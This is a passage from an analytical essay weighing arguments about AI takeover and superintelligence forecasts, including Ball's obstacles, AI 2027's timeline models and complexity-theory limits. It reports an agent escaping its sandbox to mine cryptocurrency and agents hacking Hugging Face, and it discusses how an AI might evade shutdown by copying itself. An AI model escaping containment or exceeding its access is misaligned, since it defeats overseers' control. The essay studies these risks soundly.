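These examples refute the claim that nobody can control what they can't predict, but they are weaker evidence that an AI could take over. A reactor is built with sensors and magnets around the plasma. An AI steering a society would need continual information and repeated opportunities to act, and each correction could expose its actions to people who might try to stop it. An AI that already managed a country's logistics or communications would have much of this access, but one that developers kept isolated would not.

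### Ball's four obstacles

In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, the blogger Alon T. agrees with Ball that a superintelligent AI wouldn't be omniscient. He thinks Ball sets the wrong standard, because an AI would only have to deal with complex systems better than people do. He then addresses each of the four obstacles.

On capital, he cites an AI agent called ROME. While researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were training it, the agent escaped its restricted environment and began mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to. Another AI, Truth Terminal, came to hold more than a million dollars in cryptocurrency after it promoted a token on social media. These cases show that present systems can acquire some resources. The sums are tiny compared with the billions of dollars a chip factory costs, but an AI that could do skilled work or commit fraud on a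 large scale could make much more.

Alon T. responds to the complexity objection that people reshape the world every day without perfect predictions. This is true, but it doesn't show how large an AI's advantage would be. He says a superintelligent AI would be better than people at this "by definition", but the definition doesn't establish whether it would be slightly or overwhelmingly better.

Alon T. argues persuasively that an AI could obtain secrets. At least eight spies passed information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and in 2025 nine TSMC engineers were caught photographing confidential diagrams of the company's newest chip process. An AI could also hack into computers, bribe or trick people, or wait for employees to paste confidential documents into a chatbot. But a stolen diagram doesn't contain the collective know-how that Ball had in mind. To get that, an AI would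 probably have to hire the people who have it, control their company or learn by doing the work.

In his view, oversight works only if people realize what they are dealing with, can't be fooled and coordinate well. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which shows that restrictions can fail even against current systems. But overseers can also use AI, and they can cut off a system's computing power without outwitting it in conversation, provided they act before it has copied itself elsewhere.

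Ball could reply that Alon T. considers each obstacle separately, while Ball's argument is about their combination. Suppose a takeover needs 20 steps and an AI has a 90% chance of completing each. If one failure ends the attempt, the AI succeeds only 12% of the time. But if it gets a second try at every step, its chance at each rises to 99%, and its overall chance rises to 82%. The obstacles also aren't independent, since an AI with money can hire people who have knowledge and access. So the strength of Ball's argument depends on whether people would notice an early failure and stop the AI. They might never notice a failed theft of a few thousand dollars, but a failed attack on a power grid would be hard to miss.

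### How far thinking can replace experiments

Alon T. also offers a thought experiment to replace Ball's baby in ancient Greece. An alien mind with much of humanity's knowledge runs in a data centre while the rest of the world stands still. It makes 10,000 copies of itself, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, so it does about 274 years of work in one day. He asks whether anyone could prepare for what it would have discovered by the time the world started moving again.

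The example shows how much thinking an AI could do, but it leaves out the constraint Ball cares about most, because nobody in a frozen world can run an experiment or see how people respond. Alon T.'s best evidence that thinking alone could achieve a lot is that many discoveries came from connecting existing ideas in different fields. Darwin, for instance, arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. An AI that had read everything could look for such connections systematically, though many would still need testing.

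The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, explains when experiments are necessary. Even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, you couldn't deduce how the human body works without observing it, because it depends on accidents of evolutionary history. But where people already have accurate theories, thought can lead to entirely new capabilities. For example, public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, came from existing ideas about computation.

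On this account, Ball's objection is strongest against plans that depend on new biology or on predicting particular societies, and weaker against plans that rely on software, where an AI can often test its ideas on its own computers. Nielsen thinks an AI would be far from omniscient, but he still takes the existential risk seriously. One of his concerns is that AI could find cheap and simple ways to cause enormous destruction. He doesn't know whether such ways exist, but using one wouldn't require predicting or governing the world afterwards.

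### Is being better than people enough?

Simon Lermen (2026), in *What if superintelligence is just weak?*, makes the same basic objection as Alon T., that an AI wouldn't need to be omnipotent. A commenter on his post adds that Ball's argument would also show that people can't cause human extinction, because they too need capital, face complex systems, lack hidden knowledge and run into oversight. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* makes the broader point that if chaos made ambitious plans impossible to carry out, people couldn't carry them out either.

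People have built atomic bombs, conquered empires and driven many species extinct with very limited foresight, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks unpredictability makes large plans impossible. The reply is weaker against Ball, who says only that an AI takeover is highly unlikely. Nobody knows whether people could cause their own extinction, and another participant in the discussion of Lermen's post doubted that even an AI that controlled the military and had access to biological laboratories would be certain to kill most of humanity. Nobody has ever taken over the world, although everyone who tried had rivals of roughly equal ability, and an AI might not.

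*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* also points out that a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. That is hard to believe, since it would leave little room for further human progress.

An AI's advantage over people would vary with the task. AI Impacts compares three games. In tic-tac-toe, people already play perfectly, so an AI can't do better. In chess, programs have become much better than people. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot through more than a few bounces, so an AI would have to win through faster reactions or by keeping the ball away from the disks. If politics and war are more like pinball than chess, superior intelligence alone may bring only a modest advantage.

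In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make the strongest form of the critics' case, which rests on the world's unpredictability. They expect AI to surpass people in engineering, hacking and much of science. But they think chaos makes superior intelligence less valuable the further ahead one plans, so an AI would make a better engineer than chief executive. As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on an army entrance test, where chief executives of large companies averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4, although the executives earned about three times as much. They also argue that an AI with long-term goals would compete against people with their own AI tools, and wouldn't have an insurmountable advantage.

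The Swedish figures are weak evidence because, as AI Impacts points out, companies may choose executives for other qualities, such as charisma. AI Impacts also thinks the conclusion goes too far. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence still helps when there is some chaos. Barak and Edelman are right that the relevant opponent is people with AI, but this is reassuring only if people can trust their AI. The behavior of OpenAI's agents shows that people can't always trust it.

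Proponents of AI risk also have to show more than that AI would be better than people, which is enough to win a contest but not to complete a task with a fixed standard. If people had a one-in-a-million chance of designing a working nanofactory without experiments, an AI with a thousand times the chance would still fail 99.9% of the time. Resources matter too. A participant in the pinball discussion argued that even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Someone replied that people are trying to give AI as many resources as they can.

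Proponents therefore need a route to takeover with no nearly impossible step. A commenter on Lermen's post thinks biological attacks capable of causing extinction might be implausibly difficult, but escaping from developers, persuading people and scheming clearly aren't. Those abilities would give an AI freedom and influence, but not yet control of the world.

An AI that wanted to survive without people would also have to run power stations, mines and chip factories. A reader who commented on Ball's essay agrees that takeover is unlikely until AI can do all economically important work, including building the machines that make advanced chips. But people already do all this work without predicting the course of every river. The reader argues that Ball should say which of these jobs AI will never be able to do. The essay doesn't identify any, though Ball doubts that AI will replace most human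 labour.

The obstacles Ball describes would also shrink if people came to depend on AI. Ball himself imagines a future version of Anthropic's Claude so deeply embedded in America's infrastructure and large organizations that people could hardly picture life without it. Such a system would already have much of the access and inside knowledge that an AI starting from a laboratory would lack. Lermen compares Ball's argument to the economist Robin Hanson's 2008 argument that innovation is too widely distributed for one AI to race ahead of everyone else. Lermen thinks this is a good argument about how fast AI could gain power, but not about whether it eventually could. A slower rise would still leave more time for safety research.

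## The case that forecasts of self-improving AI rest on weak models, and the reply that analysts already say so

Arguments about how far ahead a superintelligent AI could see are also forecasts about a kind of system that nobody has observed. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the best-known forecasts of self-improving AI have very little support. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they exceeded people by as much as people exceed mice.

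### Why Thorstad doubts the growth assumptions

An intelligence explosion requires extremely fast growth. If intelligence rose by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and the total reaches infinity in a finite time. In one such model in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

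Thorstad argues that a claim this strong needs equally strong evidence, because fast growth often stops. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population is now a little over 8 billion.

He also expects research to get harder as it goes on. He compares it to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. The difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove it. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of the work in a process becomes instantaneous but the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster.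 Hardware is also approaching physical limits, with transistors in the best chips only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His last reason is that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, as it did in computer chess.

This last reason is the weakest, because whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invited proponents to name a plausible measure of ability that had grown exponentially, and said that nobody had named one. METR has since published the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. It doubled about every seven months between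 2019 and 2025. The computing power that companies used also grew exponentially, so this trend doesn't show that progress is self-reinforcing, but the time horizon is the kind of measure Thorstad asked for.

The other reasons are strong objections to growth through many orders of magnitude, but they are weaker against a large, limited rise. He concedes that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Even if a bottleneck held AI research to ten times its present speed, companies could still do a decade's work in a year.

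### Chalmers's example and Bostrom's equation

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, mainly with an example. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad raises three convincing objections. First, one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns stay high over many generations of AI. Second, the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. Third, it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything themselves, so the example may not include even one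 full cycle of self-improvement.

Bostrom used the equation that Benthall later examined, in which the growth rate of intelligence equals effort divided by recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. He supposed that effort rises in proportion to intelligence I and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the growth rate proportional to I². To justify the falling recalcitrance, he supposed that AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. He thought this roughly matched advances in software and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

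Thorstad replies that effort wasn't constant and that intelligence didn't double. The research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

The eighteenfold rise weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times over that period, so although each doubling took more effort, each additional transistor took far less. Bostrom's equation concerns the effort per additional unit, and by that measure recalcitrance fell nearly as fast as he assumed. The other objection does undermine his argument, because nobody has shown that intelligence rises in step with transistor counts.

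Thorstad welcomes arguments for existential risk that don't depend on an intelligence explosion, but thinks their proponents have more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rivals and governments have longer to react. And if it has only ordinary powers, such as hacking and persuasion, proponents have to explain how those could destroy humanity, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that.

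### What the AI 2027 forecast computes

Chalmers and Bostrom gave general arguments with few numbers. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, includes many more. In the scenario, AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In the ending that its authors thought more likely, AI systems with their own goals kill almost everyone in 2030.

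A supporting model estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods works as follows:

1. Start with AI's time horizon in early 2025, which was about 15 minutes at 80% reliability.
2. Assume that the horizon first doubles in about 4.5 months. After that, either the doubling time stays constant or each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.
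3. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the two main forecasters, chose 1.5 months of human work, and Eli Lifland, the other, chose 10 years.
4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.
5. Bring the date forward to allow for AI speeding up AI research.
6. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs to get a range of dates.

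The second step matters most. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months,

which never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes. Getting from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold takes about ten doublings, or 29 months on this schedule, compared with 45 months at a constant doubling time. Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher, but on the shrinking schedule it adds only about eight months, compared with 28 on the constant one. (These figures leave out steps 4 and 5.) So the choice of curve almost erases a very large disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder has to be.

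### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) found problems at almost every stage of the code. His main objection is to the shrinking doubling times. They add up to no more than 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity in about that time from any starting point. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median date of 2035 for a superhuman coder, and the most likely date was mid-2026. The original model also treated the 10% figure as certain, though it is one of the inputs that most affect the result.

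Step 5 applies to every curve, so even the "exponential" version, with its constant doubling time, grows faster than exponentially and was not really an alternative to accelerating growth.

titotal also ran the model backwards, to see whether it fitted the past. It implied that research progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's effect over that period was between 3% and 30%.

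The authors preferred their other method, which began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores to predict when AI would reach 1.5, their estimate of the best human score. Such a curve levels off at a ceiling that is hard to estimate from early data, and the authors assumed a ceiling of 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve had almost levelled off already, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. The simulation used dates that the forecasters chose and entered by hand instead of the fitted curve. Lifland told titotal that the fit had informed those dates, but they differed from it considerably.

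To show how little the data settle, titotal drew six curves that all arguably fit METR's measurements, if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points:

| Assumption about the time horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
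| The faster doubling of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run doubling time continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The dates in the first two rows now look too early, since in August 2026 the AI Futures Project was still forecasting when AI would fully automate coding. But five of the six curves reach the lower threshold by 2031. titotal endorses none of them, and notes that most predict superhuman coders within ten years because they assume current trends continue. His critique shows that the 2025 model couldn't justify a particular date, but it gives no reason to think superhuman coders are far away.

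### The authors' reply

AI Futures Project published its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December 2025. The group had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Fixing these and a few smaller problems moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A bug in the calculation of how much AI speeds up research accounted for nine months of the delay. The group hadn't checked how well the model fitted the past before publishing it.

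They defended the shrinking doubling times and said they should have given them more than the original 45% weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR defines the horizon by comparison with people. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the doublings must eventually speed up. They answer the nanosecond example by saying that if AI today could manage only nanosecond tasks, it would be at a much earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer, so it makes no sense to change the starting horizon without changing the doubling time.

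Both replies are reasonable, but they don't show when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. AI Futures Project estimates both largely by judgement. Lifland compared how hard it would be for AI to progress from one-hour to four-hour tasks, from one-week to four-week tasks and from one-year to four-year tasks. His first comparison implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and his second implied 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the infinite horizon is 64 months away with a 7% reduction and 15 months away with a 30% reduction.

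The model mattered less to the scenario than many readers assumed. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Lifland said that the timelines forecast mainly explained the authors' reasoning, and that they made few changes to the story because moving its dates would have been a lot of work. The scenario's timing was close to what its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected when they began writing. So a bug in the code doesn't refute the scenario, but its dates rest mostly on the authors' judgement.

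### Revisions in both directions

The forecast has since moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system meets this standard when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

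By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was saying that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. In a simple version of the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The speedup minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

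The inputs are still very uncertain. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower bound on the current speedup, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The same calculation gives about 45 months with a starting value of 1.04 and 13 months with 4. All three methods produced similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

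A much larger revision followed in November. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that the company's AI progress was now roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's effect on progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. At roughly that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

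Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for this revision as proprietary, so outsiders can't check it. METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical pace. A sceptic quoted in the article said little more than that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and takes the risk of an explosion very seriously, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

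In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to reach the opposite conclusion. He finds that the tasks AI can complete in real research work are far shorter than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, and that the gap is growing. One reason is that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't released comparable figures. The two sides therefore rely largely on evidence from different companies, and both could be right about the companies they describe.

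Proponents also disagree with one another. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than just a possibility.

### Do proponents' concessions change their conclusions?

Proponents often reply that they have already acknowledged these limits. The main texts do acknowledge them, but an acknowledgement is useful only if it changes a probability, a date or a recommendation.

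Chalmers's concessions shape his conclusion. His premises hold only "absent defeaters", which are obstacles such as limits on intelligence, diminishing returns, abilities that fail to rise together, disasters, and decisions by people or machines not to build the next system. He concluded that a singularity was a serious possibility, and thought a lack of motivation was more likely to prevent it than a lack of ability. This conclusion is modest enough to withstand most of Thorstad's criticism, but it doesn't provide a probability of catastrophe.

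Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identifies the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the central unknown. These returns are the further improvement an AI gets from applying its improved abilities to AI design. Yudkowsky treated their size as an open problem and proposed that each side write down its growth curves so that some could be ruled out using historical evidence. This uncertainty limited his claims, and he offered no equation that predicts a date, but it did much less to weaken his confidence that an explosion is possible. He argued from human evolution that larger and better brains hadn't run into sharply diminishing returns. That evidence covers only the range from apes to people, so it is open to the same objection as Chalmers's example about Turing.

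Bostrom's concessions mostly leave his conclusion unchanged. He warned in the preface to *Superintelligence* that many of the book's points were probably wrong and that he might have missed something critically important. Thorstad notes that he also expected improvements to computer emulations of brains to soon run into diminishing returns, and accepted that a slower rise would give competitors more time. He still argued that the rise to superintelligence would probably take minutes to months, or at most years, and did not widen that range to reflect his general warning. His case for studying how to control AI depends less on speed, so these concessions weaken it less.

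In its August update, the AI Futures Project made explicit allowances for unknown mistakes. Lifland lengthened his forecast, though by less than in 2025 because the new model had been through more testing. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. These changes are small compared with the 25 percentage points that the 2025 forecast lost when outsiders examined it. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues say the modelling may contain errors, but that these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They also say they published quickly because the subject was urgent, which is a reason to expect more errors than usual.

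The forecasters' best defence is that people can't avoid forecasting. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to guess whether AI will transform the profession before the degree pays off, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming it won't. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, also defends imperfect models, although its author accepts much of the critique and had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero.

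titotal recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agrees, but points out that extreme uncertainty can mean very different things. If transformative AI were equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of it in the next decade would be 1%. Anyone who gives even a little weight to the short timelines common among AI company staff will get a much higher figure. This defence is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't show how far to trust any one of them.

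### What an unreliable model implies

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg offered a way to account for unreliable arguments in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They focused mainly on very small risks, such as the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Suppose a safety argument puts that chance at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious mistake. The possibility of a mistake then matters far more than the stated figure.

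Let X be a catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(A) is how likely you think the argument is to be sound. P(X|not A) is the probability you would give to catastrophe if the argument were unsound.

The formula also applies to sceptical models, which can be just as fragile as alarming ones. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. The agent picks the best productive hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. Luuk shows that a more intelligent agent's speed advantage over another agent can't exceed the ratio of their β values, however hard the problem is. If an ordinary agent has a β of 0.1, a perfect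 agent, with a β of 1, is at most ten times faster.

But that ceiling comes from the choice of 0.1. When Luuk compares an agent at 0.0009 with one at 0.9, the ceiling is 1,000. Nobody knows which value describes human scientists. The model also assumes that every test takes a fixed time, so a more intelligent agent can't design a quicker experiment.

The inputs in the following examples are purely illustrative. Suppose a sceptical model gives a 1% chance of catastrophe, you trust it at 80%, and you would otherwise say 20%. The overall probability is

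0.01 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.048, or 4.8%.

Now suppose an alarming model gives 50%, you trust it at only 30%, and you would otherwise say 5%. The result is

0.50 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.185, or 18.5%.

Doubt about the model moves both estimates towards the fallback probability, raising the sceptical one and lowering the alarming one. In the sceptical example, most of the 4.8% comes from the fallback, and lowering the fallback from 20% to 2% would reduce the total to 1.2%. In the alarming example, 15 of the 18.5 percentage points come from the model and would remain even if the fallback were zero.

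To get below 1% in the alarming example, a critic would have to put less than 2% trust in the model and also have a very low fallback estimate. So besides showing that a forecast of catastrophe is unreliable, the critic has to argue that it is almost certainly wrong and that the risk would be very low if the forecast is wrong. Thorstad comes close to the first claim, since he thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. He supports the second by arguing that it would be much harder for slower and less powerful AI to cause an existential catastrophe, but he doesn't give a probability.

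The dispute is therefore about the prior, the probability someone would give before accepting any particular model. People who see AI as one more technology whose growth will level off start with a low probability. Those who see it as a new kind of agent that might displace people, as people displaced other species, start with a much higher one. The formula doesn't determine which prior is right, and the two sides also disagree about who has to justify theirs. Measurements can narrow the disagreement, particularly measurements of how quickly AI research gets harder as AI improves.

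## Do hardness results predict what AI fails to do?

If hardness limits AI in the way that critics who argue from complexity theory expect, AI should do badly at the tasks that theorists have proved hard, and people can already check whether it does.

### Go and protein folding

Go has one of the strongest hardness results of any task that AI has mastered. In 1983 the computer scientist J. M. Robson proved that, under one common set of rules, working out who wins from a given position on an n-by-n board takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo nevertheless beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

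Robson's theorem concerns perfect play in every position as the board grows without limit, whereas AlphaGo only had to play better than Lee on a 19 by 19 board. But a program that is superhuman in ordinary games can fail in positions that someone has searched for to make it fail. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent purely to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a later program that is also stronger than any person. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the opponent.

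Protein folding has more practical value. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1998 theorists proved that finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard, even in a simplified model with only two types of amino acid arranged on a grid. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of real proteins with a typical error of about the width of an atom. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

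AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 experimentally determined structures, and it compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives instead of searching for the lowest-energy shape. If two distant parts of the chain tend to mutate together, for example, they probably touch when the protein folds. The method works less well for proteins with few known relatives, and it usually gives a single final shape without showing how the protein gets there or moves afterwards. In 2021 it gave confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many of the others have no fixed shape. AlphaFold has largely solved the prediction of stable structures for natural proteins, but it hasn't made the general problem any easier.

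### Four thousand open problems

Finding mathematical proofs is a more direct test. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is a problem in NP, and in general it is NP-hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that if P = NP, you could in theory efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long.

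On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all from an unreleased model. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly one in ten. Each success took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of OpenAI's most powerful public service. Communities of mathematicians had spent years on these problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, ten earlier results published in August would have cost about $2,000 in total to find.

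The model failed on about 90% of the problems, so it is not a fast general method for finding proofs, though it still solved hundreds of them. The failures are hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't released data on which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. Some may have no short proof, and others may only need more work. The model made a single attempt at each problem, whereas OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

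AI's failures in October were also a poor guide to what it would fail to do in November. The October release contained only partial progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, but six weeks later Anthropic's AI helped to prove it. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that this leaves P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. In June, in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), he had estimated that for every proof by AI there were hundreds of problems on which it had made no progress, compared with about ten in OpenAI's October trial.

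People often call a problem hard only because nobody has solved it, which is different from having a hardness theorem for it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that this reputation can be self-fulfilling because experts and students then spend less time on the problem. He expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

### Good approximations are now provably harder

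One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the LessWrong argument about approximation had to assume. The proof comes with a computer-checked version. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has studied the proof closely with several colleagues and Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture.

The limits that followed from the conjecture, such as those on dividing networks and placing cameras, now depend only on the assumption that P ≠ NP. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that OpenAI had also proved many of the main consequences without using the conjecture.

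OpenAI's August results included another theorem of this kind, about the closest vector problem. The problem starts with a regular grid of points in many dimensions, skewed so that its axes are far from perpendicular, and asks for the grid point nearest to a target somewhere between the points. OpenAI's model proved that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a point within a certain multiple of the shortest distance, where the multiple grows as a power of the number of dimensions.

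These theorems strengthen the critics' case that approximation doesn't always avoid the difficulty. On a particular input, though, a method may do much better than it can guarantee in general, and researchers can sometimes show how much better. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and by June researchers had shown that no other route could be even 0.01% shorter. The proof that his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and would have made no difference to someone driving it. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor.

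### Exact solutions are slightly easier

Naam and Walsh both reasoned from problems that take exponential time to solve exactly. P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems, but it wouldn't show that these problems take exponential time, because many possible running times lie between the two.

Researchers usually filled this gap by assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula in which each condition involves three variables. Under the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables in the formula and c is some constant above zero.

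In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that AI had refuted the hypothesis. Aaronson describes the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly exp(n/√log n). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives a more exact form. Leaving out a polynomial factor, the number of steps is at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n),

where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so for large enough n it falls below cn for any c you choose.

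The exponent falls very slowly as a share of n, though. For illustration, suppose C is 1 and the logarithms are base 2. With a million variables, the exponent is still 97% of n. Earlier methods needed only about 2^(0.39n) steps, and the new one wouldn't beat them until the formula had more than 10¹⁶⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Fortnow predicts that no version of the new method will ever beat the technique that practical programs use. Those programs try values, and whenever a choice leads to a contradiction, they record a condition that stops them from repeating the mistake. This can take exponential time on some formulas, but it often works well on those that engineers need to solve.

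The refutation also doesn't speed up every NP-hard problem. The best methods for finding the shortest round trip through n cities still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. The obvious way to translate this problem into a logical formula needs a variable for every pairing of a city with a position in the route, so a hundred cities need 10,000 variables. Solving that formula with the new method would take far longer than solving the original problem directly.

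Interviewed in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said he expected almost no one to see immediate consequences. He added that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough, and that later versions might improve data analysis or require stronger encryption. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted the hypothesis for years, said he felt vindicated.

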